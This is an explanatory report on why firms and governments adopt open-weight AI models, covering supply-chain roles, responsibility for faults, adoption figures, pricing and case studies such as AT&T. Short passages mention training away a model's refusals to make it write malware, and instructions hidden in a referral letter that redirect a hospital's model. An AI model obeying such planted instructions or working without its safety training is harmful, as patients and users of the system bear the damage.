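# Why firms and governments choose open-weight AI models, and who is responsible when those models misbehave

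## What is an open-weight model, and who does what when one is used?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Examples are DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or an approved cloud company controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Firms and public bodies that use open-weight models have more control over where the model runs, how they adapt it and how long it stays in service. They also take on work that the developer of a closed model does for its customers, such as monitoring for faults and correcting them, and it is often unclear who is responsible for the harm when that work is done badly.

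### Weights, training and running

The models that write text are neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units. Each unit passes numbers to units in the next layer. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A large model has billions of weights, which together determine how it responds to any input. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm, not a person, adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

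The first stage of training is by far the most expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, developers train a model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Very few hospitals, banks or ministries could do this, so almost all of them start from a model that somebody else trained.

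After this first stage, the developer trains the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen material, including examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies. Training an existing model further on a smaller set of data is called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the weights and the necessary computers can do it. For example, a radiology company might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of scans. Fine-tuning changes the weights, unlike an instruction typed in when the model is used.

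Running a model means putting new text, called the prompt, through fixed weights. The model produces its reply one token at a time. A token is about as long as a short word, and sellers measure and price use in tokens. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open-weight models still need substantial computing power and expertise to serve. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights.

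A model is also only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests and replies. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model gets only the model and has to build or buy the rest. The download includes whatever caution the developer trained into the weights, but not the filters, usage monitoring and account checks that the developer runs around its own service. Some developers publish a separate filter for others to install. An adopter also cannot assume that every developer trained in the same amount of caution, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds large disparities in safety practice between developers and between countries.

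A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish their models, can remove a listing. This will stop a casual user from getting the model, but it won't delete the copies on other people's machines.

### Why "open source" is usually the wrong name

Companies and newspapers often call these models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open source software, uses the term more strictly. Its separate Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To meet the definition, a developer must publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the model, and "data information" detailed enough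 for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data information must cover where all the training data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. The same conditions apply when a developer claims only that its *weights* are open source.

Well-known releases fall short of this standard. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none ships the data recipe. Spanz and Praas (2025) single out the Swiss model Apertus, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as models whose developers published much more about how they trained them. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested models against the definition and five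 passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The standard is demanding but reachable, so Mozilla's result reflects what prominent developers choose to withhold.

A model's licence is a poor guide to whether the model is open source. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that this does not mean they meet its definition of open-source AI. A licence governs what people may do with the files they receive, but a model can fail the definition because other files are missing. Some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, come with restrictive conditions and without their training code. The European Open Source AI Index sensibly judges each model's weights, data, code and documentation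 separately.

Without the recipe, an adopter can test how a model behaves but has little means of finding out why. It cannot check, for example, whether the training text was full of outdated medical guidance. Complete publication is hardest in medicine, because a developer usually may not share patient records. The Initiative lets a developer withhold such data if it describes them in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a set with the same structure from its own patients.

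### A hospital and its suppliers

Suppose a hospital wants software that turns the staff notes from a patient's stay into a half-page summary for the next doctor on duty. The *developer* trained the underlying model, perhaps in another country and without hospitals in mind. A *modifier*, here a small medical software company, fine-tunes the model on clinical text so it can handle abbreviations and drug names. A *host* runs the model on its own computers and sells access. The hospital is the *deployer*: it picks the model, writes the standing instructions, connects it to the records system and decides who must check the summaries. The doctor who reads them is the *user*.

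The patient does none of these things but stands to suffer most from a mistake. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls someone in this position the "recipient", a person who experiences what an AI does without having any part in producing it.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. If the hospital's own technical staff fine-tune the model, the hospital is a modifier as well as a deployer. If they also run it on machines the hospital owns or rents and controls, the hospital is self-hosting. A role can also be split between organisations. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, separates the firm that builds an application from the organisation that puts it to use, and many hospitals would buy the finished summariser from a vendor.

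The hospital can get its summaries in four ways. They differ in who holds the weights, who can see the notes and who can take the model away.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can change or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model as a service | The developer and any approved cloud partner | The developer or the cloud partner, depending on the contract | The developer |
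| Open-weight model bought from its developer | The developer, and anyone who has downloaded a copy | The developer | The developer, for its own service only |
| Open-weight model bought from an independent host | The host, and anyone else with a copy | The host | The host, for its own service only |
| Self-hosting | The hospital, and anyone else with a copy | The hospital | The hospital |

The entry on prompts for closed models is the least settled, and it matters a great deal for patient notes. In June 2026 Anthropic required at least 30 days' retention of prompts and replies for its most capable models, with no exemptions, and business customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that the company was retreating from this requirement, and that OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping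 prompts. Anthropic describes a replacement, arriving in phases from autumn 2026, that combines automated monitoring with the option of storing the retained data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

A hospital can also buy the same models through Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud company AWS. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and replies for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and may have people review them, but shares nothing with Anthropic. It keeps nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The developer of a closed model therefore cannot always read the hospital's notes, though it still sets the conditions for using the model.

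Buying an open-weight model from its developer feels much the same from day to day. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that Alibaba releases weights and also charges customers for running the models on its own cloud. The hospital still sends its notes to the developer's computers, and the developer decides which version to serve. But if the developer raises prices or retires the model, the hospital can have the same weights run elsewhere, provided the developer published the version the hospital was using.

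When an independent host runs the model, the developer only supplies a file. It may have no contract with the hospital and may not know that the hospital exists. The host sees the notes, chooses when to update the model and can compress the weights to save money, which can change the model's output. Bedrock also sells open-weight models, and developers have no access to the accounts in which their models run there, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

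Self-hosting gives the hospital the most control. No outside company needs to see a patient's notes, and no one else can alter the model or switch it off. But no one else will repair the hospital's copy either. The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every customer at once, whereas a corrected version of an open-weight model helps patients only if the hospital hears about it, tests it and installs it.

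### When a summary is wrong

Misbehaviour is harmful conduct by a model that its deployer did not intend, such as leaving a penicillin allergy out of a summary or giving a dose that appears nowhere in the notes. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that a language model, unlike a database with no matching record, always returns something, and that its prose is equally fluent whether or not the content has any basis. In misuse, a person means to do harm. A clerk might use the hospital's model to draft false insurance claims, or a criminal with no connection to the hospital might download the same weights, train away the model's refusals and have it write malware.

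Much of the public argument about open weights concerns that criminal, with some reason, since a developer that has published its weights cannot see what people do with them or trace abuse to its source. The hospital mostly has to worry about accidents, and measures against misuse may not help it much. Training a model to refuse requests for malware does not stop it from leaving out an allergy. Still, both problems can arise because outsiders can retrain the model. Tse and colleagues, whose framework separates misuse from accidents, cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. The medical software company could do such damage while trying to improve the product. Some cases also involve both problems, as when an outsider misuses the system by hiding instructions to the model in a referral letter and the hospital sees the model misbehave.

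Tracing the missing allergy back to a cause would be difficult. The fault may lie in the original weights, the fine-tuning or the host's compression. The hospital's software may have cut off the oldest pages of a long record, and the doctor may have had no time to open the notes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about limitations that others found earlier in the chain, and that no single party sees the whole chain.

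Responsibility for the allergy error can mean three things. The first is responsibility for safety work, meaning who should have tested the summaries against real notes before launch, monitored them afterwards and fixed what went wrong. The second is legal liability, meaning who has to compensate the patient or pay a fine. The third is public accountability, which Chaturvedi and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, define as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a hospital, the forum could be a health regulator, a coroner or a parliamentary committee.

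The three often fall to different people. A hospital can pay a contractor to do all the testing and still owe the patient damages. Its insurer can settle the claim without anyone explaining what happened. Its chief executive may have to account in public for a flaw in the weights that only the developer could have found. With a closed model, the hospital at least has a contract with a supplier that has the weights and the engineers to investigate the failure. A hospital that downloaded the model and runs it alone has a record of the model's inputs and outputs only if it kept one.

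## How widely are open-weight models used?

Nobody has a full count of how many people and organizations use open-weight models. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has no reason to report it, and most companies that sell access to models publish little about which ones their customers choose. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026), who maintains a public dashboard of the existing adoption measures, calls them "incredibly imprecise".

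The available figures are compatible, but they measure different things, so any one of them alone would be misleading. By October 2026, open-weight models were processing more than 70% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a commercial routing service. In August they accounted for about 14% of estimated spending there, and in June only about one in eight of the service's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production.

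### OpenRouter and its limits

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from software developers to AI models. A developer connects to OpenRouter once and can then use hundreds of models from dozens of suppliers. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles, so researchers can track demand from week to week.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, used this data to track the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those models handled 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of January 2025 when DeepSeek released R1, its first widely noticed open-weight model, and 62% a year later. By the week of 20 July 2026 their share had fallen to 23%, so almost all of the decline happened within six months, more than a year after R1's release.

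Use of the four laboratories' closed models grew throughout the period, from 0.34 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 13.19 trillion in July 2026, nearly a fortyfold increase. But total traffic on OpenRouter grew faster, from 0.53 trillion tokens a week to 58 trillion. Between January and July 2026, the volume handled by the four laboratories' closed models almost tripled, while that of all other models on OpenRouter grew more than fifteenfold.

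The remaining 77% includes closed models from other developers as well as open-weight models, some of them from the four laboratories themselves, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. For comparison, a study by Nagle and Yue, which Taboga cites, found that closed models received roughly 80% of the traffic between May and September 2025.

Chinese developers account for most of the change. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March 2026 to more than half by the summer. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August had open weights, and that seven of those eight came from China. That month DeepSeek also overtook Google in number of requests, where Google had led for 51 weeks.

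However, OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that it handles 1–2% of the world's language-model tokens, without explaining how it got that figure. *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter's data by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has a comparison that is easier to check. In late 2025 OpenRouter processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's service for developers alone averaged about 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter has grown a great deal since then, but so has the rest of the market.

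OpenRouter's customers also differ from the average buyer. A bank with a long contract with OpenAI, or one that buys Claude through AWS, has little need for a router. Routers are more useful to developers who want to compare models and change them often, and these developers are the most likely to move to a cheaper model. OpenRouter's figures therefore probably overstate the open-weight share of AI that firms buy as a service. But the figures exclude self-hosting, which tends to make them understate the open-weight share of all AI use, especially for small models that fit on a single machine.

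Token counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. Taboga notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, produced about 130 million tokens of output on a standard set of tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. A model that uses more tokens per task can therefore have a larger share of total tokens without completing more tasks.

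### Many tokens, little money

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a similar routing service called AI Gateway. Vercel says the traffic comes from production applications, meaning software that customers or staff rely on. Open-weight models gained share there even faster than on OpenRouter. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) puts their share of tokens at 7% in December 2025. The share was 11% in April 2026 and 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). It reached 36% in July and 56% in August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported on 19 October that it had passed 70% for the first time.

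Spending on open-weight models lagged behind their use. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts their share of spending at under 4% from April to June and 8.6% in July. For August, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that they had 14% of spending and 56% of tokens. Closed models had the other 86% of spending and 44% of tokens, so he calculates that the average closed token cost roughly 7.8 times as much as the average open-weight one.

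One very cheap model explains much of this gap. DeepSeek's V4 Flash handled nearly a fifth of all the gateway's tokens in July, at about a sixteenth of the average price. Anthropic handled 30% of the tokens and collected 65% of the spending. The July rise in open-weight spending came almost entirely from Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which customers bought for longer and harder tasks at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. This change is more significant than the growth in volume because customers were paying substantial prices for open-weight models to do work that had mostly gone to closed ones.

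Vercel's July report counts only four open-weight developers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It leaves out Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and gpt-oss, so its open-weight share of tokens is too low if anything. Vercel estimates spending by multiplying each customer's tokens by the developer's published price, so the spending share does not reflect any discounts for large customers. Databricks, a data company that publishes similar charts from thousands of enterprises, also uses list prices and says its figures are not what it bills.

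The gateway's total volume grew by 59% in July, which implies that traffic outside the four open-weight developers still rose by about 43%. In August, the rest of the market fell from 64% of tokens to 44%, so its volume shrank unless the total grew by more than 45%. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average price per token fell by 23.2% that month, which could be due to a move towards cheaper models. Asplund estimates that a move of this kind cut OpenRouter's own revenue per token by about 60% between March and July.

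Customers on these services change models quickly, so the shares could move again. Three in five of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway changed at least a quarter of their model mix between June and July. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models there have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. A hospital that has to test a summariser before every change could hardly switch models that often, which is another reason to doubt that gateway customers resemble the wider economy.

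### Counting firms and developers

Open-weight use looks much lower when measured by customers instead of tokens. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran at least one open-weight model in production in June, when such models handled 29% of the tokens. Heavy users probably account for much of the difference. Teams that sent between 100 and 1,000 requests a month typically relied on one model, while those sending more than 10 million used an average of 35. A firm with that many requests can give routine work to a cheap open-weight model and keep a closed one for the rest.

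Surveys of large companies suggest more caution about open weights. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports Andreessen Horowitz's survey of 100 senior executives at companies among the world's 2,000 largest, all with revenue of at least $500 million. OpenAI's models were in production at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%. More than a third of the companies preferred closed models, a proportion that had risen steadily since March 2024. The executives cited the pace of improvement in closed models, a shortage of AI staff and data security, the last of which surprised Wang and colleagues.

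The Andreessen Horowitz survey is weaker evidence against open weights than it first appears. Just over a third of companies preferred closed models, so most were either neutral or preferred open ones, and 81% were using or testing three or more model families. The sample was not random, and Andreessen Horowitz discloses that it is an investor in OpenAI. The survey appeared in January 2026, before the sharp rise in open-weight traffic. It is good evidence that large companies relied heavily on closed suppliers then, but it cannot show whether they have since added open-weight models for cheaper work.

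In a 2026 survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The survey found that 71% used closed models and half used both. These totals count someone who tries a small model on a laptop the same as someone who runs a bank's customer service on one, so the 79% is a poor measure of how heavily open models are used.

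In Mozilla's survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla also compared 954 professional developers by company size. Those at larger companies had more success getting closed models into production than those at small ones, but size made little difference for open models. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of good tools rather than to the models' abilities or the firms' budgets.

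The obstacles that developers named support part of that conclusion. In a weighted sample of 1,411, only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. The most common obstacle was high computing costs (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance and updates (24%), difficulty deploying and scaling a model (23%) and a lack of specialised support (22%). Just 12% reported no major difficulty.

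Computing costs top the list, which seems to conflict with the claim that budgets are not the problem. Mozilla defends the claim by comparing developers who gave up on open models with those who kept using them. Both groups complained about cost and compliance to a similar degree, but those who left complained more about operating the models. The comparison is helpful, but it covers only people who had tried open models, so it doesn't show how many firms were put off by the likely cost and never tried them. Mozilla also campaigns for open AI, though it deserves credit for publishing results that show where open models do badly.

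The table sets these measures side by side.

| What the figure counts | Latest result | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Taboga) | Closed models of four US laboratories: 23%, July 2026 | The other 77% includes some closed models |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway (heise online) | Open-weight: over 70%, October 2026 | Customers can switch models unusually easily |
| Spending on Vercel's gateway (Vaughan-Nichols) | Open-weight: 14%, August 2026 | An estimate from list prices |
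| Vercel's enterprise customers (Constellation Research) | About one in eight had an open-weight model in production, June 2026 | Older than the token figures, and ignores how much each customer used |
| Developers (Mozilla) | 79% use open models, 2026 | Counts experiments as well as production |
| Executives at large companies (Wang and colleagues) | Over a third prefer closed models, January 2026 | Measures preference in a small, non-random sample |

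Open-weight models are probably now used for a large share of high-volume, price-sensitive work, particularly by software companies that can switch models easily. Most spending still goes to closed models, and many firms that adopt open-weight models also use a closed supplier. There is much less evidence about hospitals, banks and public bodies, because their use rarely passes through a public gateway.

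### Do adopters run the models themselves?

Nobody appears to have measured how much open-weight use is self-hosted. OpenRouter and Vercel record requests to outside suppliers, so their data exclude an organisation that runs Qwen in its own data centre. Download counts are the usual substitute. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for example, draws partly on them to compare adoption across regions and developers. But download counts don't show how much a model is used. A bank might download a model once and serve ten thousand employees with it, while a small software company's automated test might download the same model every night.

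Modifying a model suggests more commitment than downloading it. Constellation Research cites a Hugging Face count of more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 added a day in the first seven months of 2026. But a firm can fine-tune a model and never put it to use. Fireworks, an independent model host, says more than 95% of its traffic comes from models customers have adapted with their own data.

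Hosts report very large volumes. Together AI, a competitor of Fireworks, claims more than 400 trillion tokens a month, or about 13 trillion a day. By comparison, OpenRouter's entire traffic in July was about 8 trillion a day. Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion a day, but accounts differ on what this covers. Constellation Research gives it as the company's total. Lambert describes it as the volume for customised models alone and expects the total to be well above 100 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that customised models make up 95% of traffic. These are marketing figures that outsiders cannot easily check. Amazon and Microsoft probably host much more, but Lambert has not seen either company report open-weight use separately.

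Constellation Research expects firms to take up open-weight models faster than they take up self-hosting, because a host deals with the chips, scaling and reliability. Taboga argues that only a small, though important, group of AI buyers has the equipment and staff to turn published weights into a working service. Computing costs, maintenance and deployment, which Mozilla lists as obstacles, weigh most heavily on organisations that run models themselves. Most business use of large open-weight models probably goes through a host, but this is an inference from the difficulty of self-hosting, not a count of who does it. Organisations with classified papers or patient records have some of the strongest reasons to self-host, and their use is the hardest for outsiders to see.

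## What does a firm gain by choosing open weights?

Most firms that move work to open-weight models want to cut costs, and they can get most of the saving by paying another company to host the model. Running it themselves saves little more unless they use it very heavily. A firm that self-hosts therefore usually has another reason, such as data that must stay on its premises.

### How hosts compete on price

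Anthropic sets the price of Claude, because nobody can sell access to it without Anthropic's agreement. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of that power, because anyone with enough chips can download the model and sell access to it if the licence allows. These hosts offer nearly the same product, and a customer can often switch between them by changing a few lines of code. If one host charges far more than it spends on chips, electricity and staff, another can undercut it and still make money. Taboga observes that the cost of renting chips therefore limited what anyone could charge for DeepSeek's R1.

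Prices for Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, fit this account well. Artificial Analysis, which tests models and tracks their prices, lists 15 hosts for it. The five cheapest charge a blended price of $0.90 to $1.07 per million tokens, combining the rates for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model writes).

Prices for the newer Kimi K3 vary more. Artificial Analysis lists 17 hosts, with blended prices that start at $1.72 and differ by a factor of up to 2.7. On OpenRouter, several hosts match Moonshot's prices of $3 for input and $15 for output, but one charges $1.85 and $9.50. That host produces 26 tokens a second, while another that charges $3.30 and $16.50 produces 130. Some hosts are also offline more often than others, so customers have reasons to pay more than the lowest price.

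K3's price also seems to be well above the cost of running it. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* puts that cost at $0.080 per million tokens on the most economical hardware, less than a twentieth of the cheapest blended price. The gap overstates the hosts' profit, because the SemiAnalysis figure is for a busy machine and leaves out the other costs of running a business. The two figures may also assume different mixes of input and output. Competition brings prices close to cost only when enough hosts have spare capacity, so hosts have little reason to cut prices while chips are scarce. Taboga notes that Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions after K3's release because it could not meet demand.

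### Why the price per token misleads

In July 2026, K3's list prices were 30% of those of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading general-use model. The table gives Taboga's figures for K3, Fable and three other models, including the cost of running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests on each.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost of the full test suite |
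|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | 73 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | 52 | $640 |

The test suite cost 43% as much to run with K3 as with Fable, a smaller saving than their list prices suggested. K3 would have cost about $1,690 if it had used as many tokens as Fable. It actually cost $2,437, so it used roughly 44% more tokens, ignoring any discounts for reused text. K3 was also less than half as fast, which matters when a customer or a doctor is waiting for the answer.

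Open models sometimes cost more than closed ones. xAI's closed Grok 4.5 cost less to test than GLM-5.2 and about a quarter as much as K3. DeepSeek priced R1 at less than a twentieth of the price of OpenAI's o1-preview, but Moonshot priced K3 as a competitor to the best closed models. The cost of running a test suite is only a rough guide, because it includes the cost of wrong answers. A firm that has to redo failed tasks, or pay someone to check them, needs to know the cost of each acceptable result, which it can learn only by testing models on its own work.

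By November 2026, Artificial Analysis was recommending K3.1 Pro in place of K3. The host DeepInfra still sold K3 at $2.85 for input and $14.25 for output, and gave the median prices for open-weight models as $0.43 and $1.84. Closed suppliers have also released cheaper models. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a conference credited both these releases and open models with containing their costs. A firm considering a switch to an open model should therefore compare it with its current supplier's cheaper models as well as the most expensive one.

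### When does self-hosting pay?

In 2025 closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, according to the study by Nagle and Yue. At those prices, a firm that uses a billion tokens a day, or 30 billion a month, would pay $55,800 a month for closed models and $6,900 for open models from a host, assuming it needed the same number of tokens from both. Switching to open models would save the firm $48,900 a month, or 88%.

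Self-hosting could save at most the remaining $6,900, before the cost of hardware and staff. A server with eight AI chips uses 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the firm would break even only if it rented the chips for less than $1.20 an hour each and spent nothing on maintaining them.

The median hosted prices for November 2026 are higher, so self-hosting could save the firm more. At three input tokens per output token, they average about $0.78 per million tokens, which would make the firm's hosted bill about $23,500 a month. The break-even volume is the monthly cost of self-hosting divided by the hosted price. Chip rents vary with chip type and contract length, so the table uses three illustrative round figures. The last column adds $30,000 a month for staff, roughly the cost of two engineers.

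| Rent per chip-hour | Monthly rent for eight chips | Break-even volume, rent only | Break-even volume, rent and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $11,520 | 0.5 billion tokens a day | 1.8 billion tokens a day |
| $4 | $23,040 | 1.0 billion tokens a day | 2.3 billion tokens a day |
| $6 | $34,560 | 1.5 billion tokens a day | 2.8 billion tokens a day |

These thresholds are optimistic because they assume that one server can handle the whole load and that the firm can do without it when it breaks down. Renting a spare at $4 per chip-hour raises the threshold from 2.3 billion to 3.2 billion tokens a day. The firm also pays for its server at night, when few people are using it, whereas a host can fill those hours with other customers' work.

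A very large model needs more hardware. SemiAnalysis found that K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, was cheapest to run on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Renting the rack at $4 per chip-hour would cost about $207,000 a month. A firm would have to process about 4 billion tokens a day for the rent alone to match the cheapest hosted price for K3.

Some companies are well past these volumes. The American telecoms company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, and self-hosting could well save it money. A hospital that summarised a thousand patient stays a day, at 20,000 tokens each, would use only 20 million a day. A host would charge it about $470 a month at the median prices, far less than the rent of a server. Price could lead such a hospital to choose a hosted open model, but it would need another reason to self-host.

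### AT&T and Tinder

AT&T has said more than most firms about its use of these models, though the reported figures vary. *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, cites a September 2026 *Financial Times* report that AT&T ran about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and planned to reach 70% within a year. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) also gives 40%, up from 20% in May. In August, Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* put the share at about 25%. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) gave 40%, but of employees' queries. The figures probably differ partly because the reports count different things. In all the reports, AT&T was moving quickly towards open models but still did most of its AI work on closed ones.

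AT&T had a strong reason to economise as its AI use grew. Mark Austin, a vice president in its data office, says in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy* that daily use rose from about 8 billion tokens last year to more than 45 billion, while costs stayed relatively flat. If costs had stayed exactly flat, the average cost per token would have fallen by about 82%.

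Austin's rule is to move a job to an open model if a closed model could do it more than a year ago. He estimates that open models are six to ten months behind the best closed ones, so an open model should now be able to do the same job. AT&T applied this rule to about 150 AI uses it had in production. The older jobs on closed models accounted for about a quarter of its tokens, and it began moving them. It also found seven jobs, mostly sorting things into fixed categories, that did not need generative AI.

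Open weights explain only part of the saving. AT&T built a router, a program that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it well. The router sometimes keeps a request on an expensive model because text that the model has already processed costs a tenth of the usual price, and switching would lose that discount. According to PYMNTS, routing cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56%, with a 2% loss of quality. Andy Markus, the company's chief data and AI officer, told Tan that AT&T was saving up to 80%. His own article, *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026), says "as much as 90%". These figures are AT&T's best cases, and none separates the effect of open weights from that of better routing.

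Tinder, the dating app, has gone less far, moving only some requests from non-technical users to open-weight models. Vinay Kuruvila, its chief technology officer, made the change in response to AI spending that rose from a rate of $1 million a year in January 2026 to $10 million a year by July. He considers today's best closed models good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, according to a Chinese account of the same report, 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). If open models reach that level, he sees no reason to keep paying for closed ones. Neither account includes a figure for Tinder's savings.

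The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Uber cut its cost per AI request by 34% and has kept total costs flat since March despite much heavier use. Open-weight models from outside hosts were one of several measures it used. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, found that only 6.1% of those paying for AI in July were paying for a service that hosts open models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune (2026).

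### Reasons other than price

Some firms choose open weights to keep their data away from outside AI companies. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built an internal chat system on open-weight models. It uses commercial closed models for some tasks, but according to 机器之心, it processes certain internal data only with models on its private infrastructure and sends no customer data to outside frontier models. Private computing is Digital Realty's business, so it has more of the necessary equipment and skill than most firms, and an interest in showing that the approach works.

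A firm with restrictions on its data can sometimes still use an outside host. If the concern is that a Chinese developer might see the data, an American host is enough, and *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that many users choose one for this reason. If the data may not leave the firm's premises, the firm has to host the model itself. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) that finance and healthcare firms, for which local hosting is important, are among the businesses most interested in open models.

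A firm may also want the weights so that it can fine-tune the model. AT&T found that general models lacked the telecoms knowledge it needed, so it trained Google's open-weight Gemma 4 further to make OTel. Markus says the training for version 2.0 used more than 400 billion tokens, with data from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. AT&T says that open models tuned on a company's own data can equal or beat closed ones at particular tasks. That is plausible for specialised work, but Markus's article gives no test scores for OTel 2.0. AT&T trained the model on chips in Microsoft's cloud, so a firm does not need its own hardware to fine-tune a model.

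A firm can also lose access to a closed model at short notice. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, it disabled both for every customer, while its other models stayed available. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that global access to Fable had returned by 1 July. Licence terms can also restrict access, on a smaller scale. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that JPMorgan had removed Claude from the tools available to its Hong Kong staff because of the wording of Anthropic's licence. Goldman Sachs had already made a similar decision.

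A firm with its own copy of a model could have kept using it through a shutdown like the one in June, and a firm using a hosted open model could have looked for another host. But a copy offers no protection if a government makes it illegal to use the model. It is also unclear how many firms switched models because of the shutdown. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes analysts who expected companies and governments to look for alternatives, but names no firm that had switched because of the order. For a hospital, the routine retirement of a model version it has tested is probably a more common problem than a government order.

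Finally, some software companies worry that their AI supplier will become a competitor. In August 2026, Fitz Nowlan, who is responsible for AI at the software company SmartBear, told Kulp that open-weight models would avoid the risk of an AI laboratory launching a rival product. SmartBear was still testing the models and weighing their costs at the time. A laboratory could still build a rival product after SmartBear stopped using its models, but SmartBear would no longer be paying that rival for an essential part of its own software or sending it prompts that may reveal how the software works.

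## Why do many firms stay with closed models?

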